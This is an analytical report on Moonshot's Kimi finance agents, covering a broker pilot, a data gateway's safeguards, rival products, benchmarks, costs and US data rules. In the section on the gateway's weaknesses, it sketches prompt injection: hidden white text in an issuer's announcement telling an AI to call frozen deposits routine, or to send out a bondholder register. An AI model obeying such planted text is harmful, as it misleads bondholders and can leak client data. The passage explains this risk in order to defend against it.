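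Moonshot doesn't report an error rate or a control group. For a fair comparison, CSC Financial could have assigned announcements at random to staff with and without the agent, then had a senior colleague grade the reports without knowing which ones were written with the agent. As with the sample tasks, Moonshot doesn't say how anyone measured the original time. The staff may also have worked faster because they knew their managers were watching the pilot.

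Sixty reports are too few to show that an agent is reliable, even if every one was right. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 3% of its drafts has about a one-in-six chance of producing 60 in a row without one (0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16). CSC Financial could estimate the error rate better by running the agent on several hundred old announcements and comparing its drafts with the reports that staff published on them.

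It is also unclear what staff did in the remaining ten minutes. If a draft is six pages long, like CITIC Securities', the reviewer has at most 100 seconds per page, because the ten minutes must also cover reading the issuer's announcement and checking the list of bonds. That is possible for a simple event and a standard template, but a complicated event would take longer. Moonshot doesn't say whether its figure includes the time the manager takes to approve the report.

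### The five measures in one request

CSC Financial needs a gateway, a checkpoint for requests and data, because the pilot used Moonshot's hosted agents. These agents run in a sandbox in the cloud, so some of the broker's information goes to an outside company.

The hosted service has few built-in controls over individual actions. Moonshot AI's *创建智能体*, part of the manual for the September test version, lists only one permission setting for a tool, "always allow". Customers can switch a tool off, which hides it from the model, but they can't make the model wait for a person's approval before using a tool that is on. The standard tools include running code and opening web pages. Customers can send the agent's outside traffic through a proxy, a server that can filter it, but Moonshot's internal connections bypass the proxy. The gateway may work this way, though Moonshot hasn't published its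 design.

A hypothetical example shows what the five measures are supposed to do. A toll-road company announces that a court has frozen ¥300 million of its bank deposits. An employee at CSC Financial gives the agent the announcement and accidentally attaches a spreadsheet of bondholders' names and holdings.

The gateway first classifies data by the broker's own rules on which information may leave the firm. It lets the announcement through because it is public, and blocks the spreadsheet because it contains confidential client data.

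The next step protects personal information. The announcement ends with the mobile number of the company's finance director. The agent doesn't need the number to write the report, so the gateway masks it before the text reaches the model.

The agent then searches CSC Financial's records for the company's bonds. The gateway checks that the agent has permission for this search, allows it, and inspects the reply, which lists three bonds. When the agent tries to open the register of bondholders, the gateway blocks the request because permission for one search doesn't cover another.

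The draft shows the source and date of its facts and marks anything that still needs checking, such as whether the company had set aside the frozen money for its next interest payment. The employee phones the company to find out, corrects the draft and sends it through the broker's normal approval process.

Finally, the gateway keeps a record of the whole task for auditors. A simple version might look like this:

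| Time | Item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Issuer's announcement | Allowed, public |
| 10:02 | Spreadsheet of bondholders | Blocked, client data |
| 10:02 | Finance director's mobile number | Masked |
| 10:03 | Search for the company's bonds | Allowed, three found |
| 10:03 | Request for the register of bondholders | Refused, no permission |
| 10:05 | Draft report | Sent to staff, one point to check |

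If a regulator questions the report a year later, CSC Financial can check the record to see what the agent read and what the gateway blocked.

The pilot was probably an easy test of data classification and privacy protection, because issuers' announcements and the finished reports are both public. Loan files and takeover plans contain far more confidential information, so success with bond reports is only weak evidence that the gateway is ready for them.

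### What the checks can miss

Software can recognise a phone number or a file marked "confidential" quite reliably, but it has more trouble with a secret in an ordinary sentence. For example, "The chairman will resign on Friday" contains no account number or other obvious warning sign, but it could move the price of a company's bonds.

Misleading text inside a document is harder to stop. A language model reads its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, and may follow a command hidden in a document, which is called prompt injection. The toll-road company could add a line in white text on a white page telling any AI model to describe the frozen deposits as routine. The announcement would still be public, the agent would not need a forbidden tool, and the draft would cite the correct source. All five measures could therefore work as designed and still let the misleading report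 through, unless the reviewer noticed that it was too mild.

The gateway would limit the damage from other hidden commands. If one told the agent to send the bondholder register to an outside address, the agent wouldn't have permission to open the register. But permissions can't ensure that the reports the agent is allowed to write are accurate. A reassuring announcement from an issuer may be enough to mislead the agent, even without a hidden command.

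Human review should catch many of these problems, but reviewers can trust a fluent draft too readily. 聯合新聞網 reported that in October 2026 the Securities Association of China criticised analysts for using false AI output in public without checking it. The article gave two examples from earlier Chinese media reports and online accounts. One analyst predicted three consecutive US interest rate cuts starting in the third quarter of 2026, relying on a model that had no access to current financial news. A research team at another broker published a forecast that electric and other new-energy vehicles would make up 98% of new car sales in China by 2030. The AI had based the forecast on an outdated sales model from 2022.

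In the second case, a source and date beside each figure would have let a reviewer see that the forecast relied on old data, though someone still has to check them. Expertise alone may not be enough, since the banking specialist in Botti and colleagues' small study did worse with AI.

Careless review can let more faulty reports reach bondholders even if the agent's drafts get no worse. Suppose 5% of the drafts contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 1% of the published reports will be wrong. If they come to trust the agent and catch only half, the share rises to 2.5%.

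CSC Financial could test its reviewers by putting a few deliberate errors into drafts and counting how many they catch. Staff could also list the affected bonds themselves before seeing the agent's list, which would take a few minutes but make a missing bond much easier to spot. Moonshot doesn't say whether the pilot included either check.

The audit record is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. It can show that a reviewer approved a draft 40 seconds after opening it, if the system records those times, but a manager has to read the records to notice a pattern of such quick approvals.

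Outsiders have little other evidence for judging Moonshot's safeguards. *Kimi OK Computer*, a 2025 entry in the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers an earlier Kimi agent. It found no published safety framework and no compliance with existing standards. The gateway is newer and may be an improvement, but a broker would be wise to test it before relying on it.

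### Chinese rules for a securities firm

CSC Financial must follow general data laws, securities industry rules and the duties of a bond trustee. The firm's own requirements should reflect all of these, and the gateway is meant to turn those requirements into automatic checks.

Under China's Data Security Law, organisations sort data by importance and protect it accordingly. In June 2026 six government agencies, including the central bank and the securities regulator, issued a guide on how to do this for financial information services. Han Kun's *从原则到细则* (2026) explained that the guide includes numerical thresholds for when a collection of personal information may count as "important data", which needs stricter protection. The securities industry also has its own data rules, including the securities regulator's measures on network and information security, which have covered investors' personal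 information since May 2023. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a firm should handle only the minimum personal information it needs for a task, and Moonshot says the gateway follows the same principle.

A trustee has the same duties when an agent writes the first draft. The Securities Association's code requires trustees to act diligently and to have internal rules for the work. CSC Financial's rules should presumably now cover when staff may use the agent and who checks its drafts. American brokers are in a similar position because FINRA, their industry regulator, applies its existing rules to generative AI, as its *GenAI* explains.

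The Securities Association has been more specific about research reports. According to 聯合新聞網, it told brokers to check AI output for accuracy, logic and compliance, and to forbid analysts from using unchecked data, opinions or conclusions. It also found that brokers generally had not defined where analysts may use AI. These demands apply to one of the main jobs Moonshot wants Kimi to do for brokers, though they don't directly cover trustee reports.

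Other institutions on Moonshot's customer list are subject to different rules. ICBC, as a bank, falls under *关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见* (2026), which the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued for banks and insurers in June. Its 32 recommendations cover management, data, computing power and risk. A week after the Kimi launch, the regulator's Shanghai office published 16 measures that encourage banks and insurers to use AI agents but require them to control entry to high-risk uses and manage outsourcing risks, according to etnet's *上海金監局推16項措施，促銀行保險業深化人工智能應用* (2026). Fund managers such as E Fund have had their own AI standards since the spring. *China Issues First AI Standards for Fund Managers* (Liang, 2026) reports that these set separate requirements for each layer of a system, from the hardware to the final application.

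Brokers were already cautious about agents before Moonshot launched its package. In March 2026, at least 15 of them banned staff from installing OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, on work systems without permission, etnet reported. The industry's emerging precautions included giving agents as little access as possible, keeping them away from client and trading data, and having a person make the final check at important steps. Moonshot's gateway includes many of the same precautions, which suggests that the company was responding to needs brokers had described to it.

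The industry is only starting to develop common standards. On 20 November, 21 institutions formed an alliance for AI in the securities industry, led by the Securities Association under the guidance of the securities regulator. An official told members to run pilots before wider use and to make safety the foundation, according to etnet. The official also said the alliance must not endorse any supplier or product, which rules out recommending Moonshot's gateway. But one of its five working groups will deal with evaluation and could develop the kind of independent test that the CSC Financial pilot lacked.

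The regulator has not yet settled who is responsible when AI makes a mistake. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported that its chairman, Wu Qing, said in November that research on liability, data security and client protection needed to move faster. The law on bond trustees was unclear even before AI. Han Kun wrote in 2023 that no rule settled how far a trustee must guarantee the accuracy of its routine reports. If an AI-drafted report misled investors, they would probably seek compensation first from CSC Financial, which published it under its name. Whether the broker could recover any of the cost from Moonshot would depend on their contract, which is not public.

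## Kimi beside OpenAI's and Anthropic's finance products

Moonshot's finance package was the third such product from a leading AI company in eight days. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Financial Services on 10 September 2026, and Anthropic introduced Claude for Financial Advisors on 14 September. Anthropic had already released ten finance agents in May. All these products connect a general-purpose model to financial data and give it instructions for particular jobs, but they serve different users and give customers different amounts of control.

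The American products are not a practical alternative for most of Moonshot's named users, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China. Kimi's direct competitors there are Chinese, and 聯合新聞網 mentioned two of them. 財躍星辰 is building a research platform with the broker Zhongtai Securities, using a library of skills that connects to the broker's existing tools. Z.AI has worked more closely with the payments network China UnionPay since June on risk control and payments made by agents.

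### ChatGPT for Financial Services

OpenAI developed its product with two American investment banks, Morgan Stanley and Evercore, and aimed it first at investment bankers and equity researchers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), the two banks' teams had the most trouble getting reliable access to data and producing good documents. Moonshot's package addresses the same two problems.

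Kimi sends a request to a supplier's server whenever it needs a figure, while OpenAI keeps copies of data from Daloopa, PitchBook, LSEG News and Crunchbase on its own servers, indexed for its models. The data covers company accounts, transcripts of results calls, news and private companies, and customers don't need separate contracts with the suppliers. OpenAI also plans to train its models further to find and interpret this data.

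OpenAI can highlight the exact table or passage behind a figure because it has its own copy. Its example is adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax and depreciation, also excluding costs the reporting company considers unusual. A banker can open the supporting notes, see which costs the company left out, and decide whether to use the figure in a valuation. In its manual, Moonshot promises only that users can trace data to its publisher. But a copy can be out of date, which matters most on the day a company reports its results.

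Many banks already pay for data, so OpenAI is working with S&P Capital IQ, LSEG, MSCI, Dow Jones Factiva and Moody's on a shared login that would recognise what each user is allowed to see. OpenAI also offers more than 50 other connections, and has used automated tests to make those to S&P Global and FactSet more reliable. S&P Global and Crunchbase praised the product in statements for OpenAI's launch page, but neither is known to have done the same for Kimi.

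Bank administrators can create separate workspaces, which would keep a team advising on a takeover apart from colleagues who publish research on the same company. They can decide which staff may use each skill, stop a connected app from changing files, and export activity logs for an investigation. OpenAI doesn't train on customers' business data by default. It sells the product only to "eligible financial institutions" and gives no public price.

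### Anthropic's ten agents

Anthropic's May release covers more of a financial firm's work than either OpenAI's product or Kimi's. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes each agent as a template that combines skills, data connections and subagents. Subagents are additional Claude models that do part of the job, such as choosing comparable companies. The table matches each agent with the nearest of Kimi's nine skills.

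| Anthropic's agent | The job | Nearest Kimi skill |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch builder | Listing possible deal targets and drafting a presentation | Institutional slides |
| Meeting preparer | Writing a briefing before a client call | – |
| Earnings reviewer | Reading company results and updating models | Results comment |
| Model builder | Creating and maintaining financial models | Institutional financial modelling |
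| Market researcher | Following news about industries and companies | Institutional research report |
| Valuation reviewer | Checking a valuation against similar companies and the firm's standards | – |
| General ledger reconciler | Matching accounts and calculating the value of a fund | – |
| Month-end closer | Working through the monthly accounting checklist | – |
| Statement auditor | Checking financial statements for errors and gaps | – |
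| KYC screener | Reviewing the documents that prove who a client is | – |

The bottom five are for accounting, checking and compliance staff, and Moonshot has no ready-made skill for any of them. Two of them, the valuation reviewer and the statement auditor, examine other people's work. Moonshot's skills mostly produce first drafts, so its customers have to organise the checking themselves. But Moonshot has skills for Hong Kong listings, analysts' consensus forecasts and portfolio reviews that have no close match among the ten.

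Firms can run an agent beside an analyst on a desktop computer or let it work alone on Anthropic's servers, for instance overnight. When it runs on the servers, firms can set permissions for each tool, store passwords in a protected vault and inspect a log of every action. The September test version of Moonshot's hosted service offered less control over individual tools.

Claude already connected to FactSet, S&P Capital IQ, MSCI, PitchBook, Morningstar, LSEG and Daloopa, and Anthropic added eight sources in May. One of them, Guidepoint, has more than 100,000 transcripts of interviews with industry experts, which would be useful for a report like Moonshot's quantum example. Moody's contributed an app with data on over 600 million companies. Customers generally need their own subscription to each data source they connect.

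Anthropic's page lists customers including the private equity firm Carlyle and Walleye Capital, a hedge fund where all 400 people use the programming tool Claude Code. FIS, which makes software for banks, is building an agent to investigate suspected money laundering. FIS and Amalgamated Bank expect it to cut the time for each case by about 98%, according to PYMNTS. This is a projection by companies with an interest in the product, so it is weaker evidence than even Moonshot's 60 bond reports.

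Citi is also an Anthropic customer. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, from October 2025, says that Citi chose Claude for its AI developer platform because of its planning and coding abilities. This use is to help Citi's programmers rather than to analyse companies. CNA's *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption*, a Reuters report from May 2026, also names Citi among the firms that have adopted Anthropic's technology.

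### Claude for Financial Advisors

Anthropic's September product is for advisers who manage the savings of individuals and families. It helps them prepare for client meetings, review portfolios and handle follow-up work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets financial advisers with new Claude tool*. Its data comes mostly from the systems where advisers keep client records and investments, including Charles Schwab, Addepar, Envestnet and Orion.

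Schwab's connection gives Claude access to clients' balances, holdings, transactions and movements of money. About 16,000 advisory firms use Schwab's services, so Anthropic can reach a large part of the market through this one partner. Claude has to ask the adviser's permission before taking any action, and it keeps a log. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Targets Financial Advisors With New Claude Tool* reported that Claude also checks text meant for clients against the SEC's marketing rule, which limits what advisers may claim in advertising. That check is a safeguard for one specific job, whereas Moonshot's five measures are general and require each institution to supply its own rules.

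Cohen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Enterprise plan urged for advisors in Claude roll-out*, reported that Anthropic's Enterprise plan has better data controls but that smaller advisory firms may struggle to pay for it. Kimi users similarly choose between an ordinary account and the business version.

### The four products compared

| | Kimi finance package | ChatGPT for Financial Services | Claude finance agents | Claude for Financial Advisors |
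|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched (2026) | 17 September | 10 September | 5 May | 14 September |
| Main users | Banks, brokers and funds, mostly Chinese | Investment bankers and equity researchers | Banks, fund managers and insurers | Advisers to individuals |
| Data | Wind, Eastmoney, S&P Global, Caixin | Daloopa, PitchBook, LSEG News, Crunchbase | FactSet, S&P Capital IQ, Morningstar, Moody's | Schwab, BlackRock, Vanguard, Addepar |
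| Tasks | Models, reports, slides, briefings | Research, models, client documents | Research, accounting, client checks | Meetings, portfolio reviews, follow-up |
| Safeguards | Five measures, tested in a pilot | Separate workspaces, access by role, logs | Permission for each tool, logs | Adviser's approval, logs, marketing check |
| Named firms | CSC Financial, ICBC, CICC and others | Morgan Stanley and Evercore, as design partners | Carlyle, Walleye, FIS | Schwab and BlackRock, as data partners |
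| Price | Any Kimi account; business seats $599 a year | Not public | Part of every paid Claude plan | Enterprise plan recommended |

Kimi is the easiest of the four to try because anyone can install its skills. It is also the only one with deep coverage of mainland Chinese companies and the only one built on a model that a bank could download and run itself. However, its published safeguards are the least finished.

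Some of the named firms are better evidence of use than others. Morgan Stanley and Evercore helped design OpenAI's product, so they have presumably tested it, but they may not use it across the bank. Schwab and BlackRock supply data to Anthropic's product, but their own staff may not use it. Moonshot's list is harder to judge than either because only CSC Financial's use is described.

### Why AI companies want finance customers

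Finance is Anthropic's second-largest market. In July 2026, financial services and insurance made up 25% of its annual recurring revenue, behind programming and software engineering at 36%, according to investor material that 聯合新聞網 cited. According to the same material, Anthropic expects finance to overtake programming in 2027. In May, Anthropic told Reuters that finance was second to technology in its revenue from businesses and that financial institutions made up about 40% of its 50 largest customers. A slide at its New York event that month read "Coding has changed forever. Finance is next", CNA reported.

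The 25% may include a lot of programming by software engineers at financial firms, as with Citi's developer platform and Walleye's use of Claude Code. It is not clear whether the investor material counts this work as finance or programming. The figure shows that financial firms spend heavily on Claude, but not that a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from jobs like valuing companies or writing credit reports.

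Large customers make the market especially attractive. Anthropic's listing prospectus, which PYMNTS summarised in November, listed more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 that had brought in at least $10 million. Even the largest standard Kimi Business order would fall below the $100,000 threshold. To earn similar amounts from banks, Moonshot needs customers that pay by the token or sign special contracts.

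OpenAI, too, was trying to make corporate customers a larger part of its business when it launched its finance product, according to Chepkova's *OpenAI Builds Finance-Focused ChatGPT for Banks and Analysts* (2026). In May, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares and needed to show that businesses would pay for agents, as The Decoder pointed out in *Anthropic ships ten AI agents for finance*. Moonshot was also preparing to list when it launched its package.

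Like Moonshot, Anthropic has a customer with a financial interest in its success. The Decoder reports that Goldman Sachs is both a client of Anthropic and a partner in a $1.5 billion venture, with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, to introduce AI at companies that private equity firms own. An endorsement of Claude from Goldman therefore deserves as much skepticism as an endorsement of Kimi from HSG. Unlike Moonshot, however, Anthropic can also point to thousands of large customers with no such tie.

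American Banker's *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* suggested that wide adoption of the tool would make entry-level analysts less relevant at investment banks. Those analysts now do much of the searching, modelling and slide-making that all three companies want to automate, and banks have traditionally trained their future senior staff through this work.

### How a finance benchmark works

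A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers, which lets people compare models under the same conditions. One of the best known in finance is Finance Agent, from the American testing company Vals AI. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) describes the original version as 537 questions that finance experts wrote and checked. The model gets a calculator, access to the web and a tool for searching live company filings on EDGAR. The questions fall into nine categories:

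| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | Find a number in a filing |
| Qualitative retrieval | Find a description or an explanation |
| Complex retrieval | Bring together information from several places |
| Numerical reasoning | Calculate something from several figures |
| Adjustments | Recalculate a figure, for example without one-off costs |
| Beat or miss | Compare results with what the company had forecast |
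| Trends | Follow a figure over several periods |
| Financial modelling | Make an estimate from figures and assumptions |
| Market analysis | Assess an event or a company's position |

Here is an invented question of the numerical kind: "By how many percentage points did Walmart's operating margin change between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025?" The agent might begin with this search, which uses the settings that *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) lists for the EDGAR tool:

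```json
{"query": "operating income",
 "form_types": ["10-K"],
 "ciks": ["0000104169"],
 "start_date": "2025-01-01",
 "end_date": "2025-12-31",
 "top_n_results": 5}
```

The long number identifies Walmart in the SEC's records. The tool returns only a list of filings with their dates, types and web addresses, so the agent has to choose the right one, open it and find the income statement. That statement covers both years, so one report is enough. The agent then divides operating income by revenue for each year, gets 4.31% and 4.17%, and subtracts to get 0.14 percentage points.

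The model could go wrong by copying the 4.4% that Walmart prints, which uses a narrower definition of revenue, and subtracting its own 4.17% to get 0.23. It could also spend too long on irrelevant search results. A model passes a question only if its final answer meets the test's criteria and it stays within a limit on tool calls. Answers of 0.23 and 23 would both fail, although a reviewer at a bank would catch only the second at a glance.

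Small differences between scores mean little. A model with a true success rate of 60% would usually score between 56% and 64% on 537 questions, depending on which questions the test happened to include. Vals AI has published only 50 questions for outsiders to practise on, and the same model could easily score between 46% and 74% on those. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

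### Kimi's scores

Kimi was a little behind the leaders on this test in the spring of 2026. Moonshot's model at the time, Kimi K2.6, answered 57.8% of the questions correctly and ranked 19th, according to Vals AI's *Kimi K2.6 Thinking* (2026). It scored 68.2% and ranked sixth on Corp Fin, a Vals AI test based on long credit agreements. K2.6 may have been better at reading a document it had been given than at finding the right one.

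By early May, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* benchmark with 64.37%. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, scored 60.39%, 0.2 points behind Meta's Muse Spark, a gap of about one question in 537. Models did best at simple retrieval, which Vals AI described as easy but time-consuming for human analysts. That fits Moonshot's claims of large time savings on jobs where much of the work is collecting figures.

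Anthropic advertised the 64.37% when it launched its ten agents on 5 May. A week later Vals AI released a second version of the test, on which scores were lower and are not comparable with those from the first. An early ranking of 25 models in LLM Stats' *Finance Agent v2* showed an average of about 40%, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash leading at 57.9%. Those models are now out of date, so a bank choosing a supplier should compare the v2 scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

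Newer Kimi models have done well on broader tests that include finance or office work:

| Test | Date | Kimi | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | July 2026 | K3: 1,668 | Claude Fable 5: 1,760; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,743 |
| AutomationBench-AA | July 2026 | K3: 53% | No model scored higher |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | October 2026 | K3.1 Pro: 64.4% | Claude Opus 5.5: 62.2%; GPT-6 Astra: 54.4% |

GDPval-AA compares two models' work on the same professional task, in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Its scores are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that Kimi should win:

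Kimi's share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's rating − Kimi's rating) ÷ 400))

*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 was 92 points below Claude Fable 5 in the July ratings. Based on those ratings, K3 should have won about 37% of comparisons with Claude Fable 5 and about 39% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a user who saw only one piece of work from each model could easily have preferred Kimi's. K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA, which is closer to what the finance package does because its tasks run across several business programs.

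OfficeQA Pro is the only one of these tests built around financial documents. K3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on it is narrow and may be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra is much larger. OpenAI, however, calls GPT-6 Astra state of the art at retrieving information, reasoning about finance and producing documents. That claim and the OfficeQA Pro result can both be true if the claim rests on other tests, and companies naturally publicise the tests on which they do well.

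*FrontierFinance*, a benchmark for finance agents published in August 2026, cites at least six other benchmarks from the same year, including Hedge-Bench, on financial reasoning, and Fin-RATE, on SEC filings. New tests appear this quickly partly because models improve so fast. A customer may find that nobody else has used the test a supplier favours.

### Why a score doesn't describe the finance package

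Vals AI and the other testers evaluate a model with the tools that the test provides. Moonshot's customers get the model with data from Wind and S&P Global and nine skills, and either the data or the skills could change the results substantially. If a model fails 40 of 100 questions, 20 because it never finds the right figure and 20 because it misuses the right figure, a perfect database could fix the first 20 and raise the score from 60 to 80, but it wouldn't fix the rest. A good skill might, for example with an instruction to always use total revenue when calculating a margin.

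The additions can also cause errors. A skill that specifies one definition of revenue will give the wrong answer when the user wants another. A model with several databases can mix up their differing figures, which it could not do with EDGAR alone.

Finance Agent relies on English filings from American-listed companies, but CSC Financial's agent reads Chinese bond announcements, and a fund manager like E Fund will mostly want to know about companies that don't file with the SEC. FinGAIA, a Chinese benchmark for finance agents, should be a better guide for such users, although it dates from 2025 and may now be too easy to separate the best models.

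The testers ran K3 at its highest reasoning setting, at which the model writes out long calculations before it answers. A customer who chooses a quicker setting to save money may get worse results. A benchmark that grades one final answer also does not measure whether a 40-page report is well argued or whether an analyst can check it in a reasonable time. Models succeed much less often on whole investment banking tasks, which suggests that complete jobs are much harder.

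The same caution applies to the American products. OpenAI has added its own copies of databases to GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's score on OfficeQA Pro is weak evidence of how ChatGPT for Financial Services would handle a bank's documents. A bank with access to several products could learn more by giving each the same 50 tasks from its own files and having staff grade the results without knowing which product produced them.

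### What it costs to analyse one annual report

For a single reading of a report, the cost is easy to work out:

Cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The table assumes a 200,000-token report and a 5,000-token summary. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it uses Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their April 2026 launch prices. Both companies have newer models, whose prices a buyer can put into the same formula.

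| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Reading the report | Writing the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | 40 cents | 5 cents | 45 cents |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | 60 cents | 7.5 cents | 67.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 / $25 | 100 cents | 12.5 cents | 112.5 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | 100 cents | 15 cents | 115 cents |

K3.1 Pro costs 40% as much as Claude Opus 4.7 here. The actual ratio would be a little different, because the two companies' tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

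Reasoning adds to the cost because the companies charge for it as output. If each model wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning before its summary, K3.1 Pro would cost 95 cents, Claude Opus 4.7 about $2.38 and GPT-5.5 $2.65. If K3.1 Pro needed twice as much reasoning as each of the others, its cost would rise to $1.45 and it would lose part of its price advantage.

Agents cost even more because they reread the same text at every step. Suppose an agent running on K3 keeps the whole report in its context for 20 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each. The first reading costs 60 cents, the next 19 together cost $1.14 at the reduced price for text still held on Moonshot's servers, and the output costs 30 cents, for a total of $2.04. Without the reduced price, the total would be $12.30. These figures exclude subscriptions and data charges.

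The price difference between suppliers hardly matters for a single report. Claude Opus 4.7 costs 67.5 cents more than K3.1 Pro, which equals about 24 seconds of work by an analyst who costs a bank $100 an hour, so Claude is the better buy if its summary takes half a minute less to check. Price matters more when nobody reads every result. A fund that screens 10,000 annual reports a year would pay $4,500 with K3.1 Pro, $11,250 with Claude Opus 4.7, and far less than either with DeepSeek's cheaper August model.

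## What a US bank would face in using Kimi

A US bank could use Kimi through Moonshot's own service, rent Kimi K3 from an American cloud company, or download the weights and run them on its own machines. The choice affects who can read the bank's documents, which US rules apply, and how much trouble a US blacklisting of Moonshot would cause. Citi is a useful hypothetical case because it is based in New York and has a growing business in China, though only NewsBytes has reported that it uses Kimi.

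### Three ways to run it

| | Moonshot's service | K3 on a US cloud | K3 on the bank's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the bank's text | Moonshot | The company that runs the model | The bank |
| Who can switch it off | Moonshot | The cloud companies, and possibly Moonshot through its agreement with them | The bank |
| What remains of the finance package | Everything | The model | The model |

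Only Moonshot's service includes the nine skills, the data plugins and the hosted agents, but to use it the bank must send its questions and documents to Moonshot. Moonshot promises business customers that it won't train on their data, but they also need to know who else might receive it. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had passed live customer conversations to Claude and used the answers as training data, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* put the number at more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. Some involved footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu.

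If the allegation is true, a bank's confidential file could have reached a company the bank had no contract with. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and has an interest in making it look careless. But Anthropic can see the traffic on its own servers, so its allegation is better evidence than a rival's general suspicion.

K3 has been available to customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform since July. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explained that Microsoft handles purchasing, user identities and billing, while the American company Fireworks AI runs the model. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* warns that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems and that Foundry's terms on where data stays don't apply. A bank that has already approved Microsoft as a supplier would therefore have to examine Fireworks separately.

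Microsoft hosts an older model itself, according to its *Kimi K2.5*, and Amazon's documentation lists K2.5 on the Bedrock service. A cautious bank could use either service and accept a weaker model.

In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer K3 directly on their clouds and wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. Outlook Business reported in *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* that the parties had yet to agree on access to data and on how to audit token use. Both points matter to banks. To check its share of the revenue, Moonshot might ask for usage records, which could reveal how heavily a particular customer relies on Kimi even if Moonshot never sees the customer's text.

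If one host stopped offering K3, a bank could move to another. Willison counted seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them charging the same as Moonshot.

If the bank ran Kimi on a US cloud or its own machines, it would have to rebuild the rest of the package. It could connect EDGAR and its own S&P subscription through MCP, and it could write its own skills because the format is open. It would need its own contract for Wind. The K3 licence covers the weights, code and documentation but doesn't mention the nine finance skills, so the bank should ask before copying them. Citi's developers already build agents on Citi's Arc platform, so this work would be familiar.

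### The hardware and the licence

K3's weights take up roughly half a byte per parameter:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, probably because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require 12 chips, leaving only about 130 gigabytes for the text of everyone using the model. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would have about 9 terabytes of memory, enough to serve many people at once.

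Renting 64 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1.7 million a year. The same money would pay for about 2.5 million readings of a 200,000-token annual report through Moonshot's service, where K3 costs 67.5 cents a reading. Even compared with Claude Opus 4.7, at $1.125 a reading, the bank would need to process about 1.5 million reports a year before its own chips were cheaper. Few banks have that many long documents to read, although agents that reread the same text could reach that volume with fewer documents. Most banks that chose to run K3 themselves would therefore do so for control rather than to save money.

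The licence on Moonshot AI's download page for K3 exempts internal use from the two clauses that restrict large companies. Use stops being internal if the bank makes the software, its capabilities or its outputs available to third parties. An analyst's private notes are internal, but a research report that K3 drafted and the bank sent to clients probably isn't.

Such a report wouldn't make the bank a seller of model access, so the bank wouldn't normally need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The other clause is more awkward because it requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. If a wealth management service earned $25 million a month and showed clients summaries written by K3, its screens would have to prominently name a Chinese model that US officials allege was copied from American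 ones. The bank could avoid this by using Moonshot's official products or a host that Moonshot has certified.

The licence has no expiry date, and Moonshot has no technical way to switch off a copy that runs on a closed network. But Moonshot provides the software without a warranty and accepts no liability, so a bank that lost money through a K3 error couldn't expect the company to pay.

### The Justice Department's data rule

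The main US law on sending Americans' data to China is a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, which has applied since 8 April 2025. It limits the access that Americans may give "covered persons" to bulk sensitive personal data. Its countries of concern include mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. Moonshot is a covered person because it is a Beijing company. Signing with a Moonshot subsidiary in another country wouldn't avoid the rule, because majority ownership from a country of concern is enough to make a company a covered person, according to Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025).

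The rule, published in Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), has a separate threshold for each kind of data. Two matter most to a bank:

| Kind of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Personal financial data, such as account balances and credit reports | 10,000 US persons |
| Covered personal identifiers, such as names linked to account numbers | 100,000 US persons |

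The count covers everything the bank shares with the same company over 12 months. A lending team that sent Moonshot the files of 50 new customers every working day would pass 10,000 after about 200 working days. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data, so removing the names wouldn't help.

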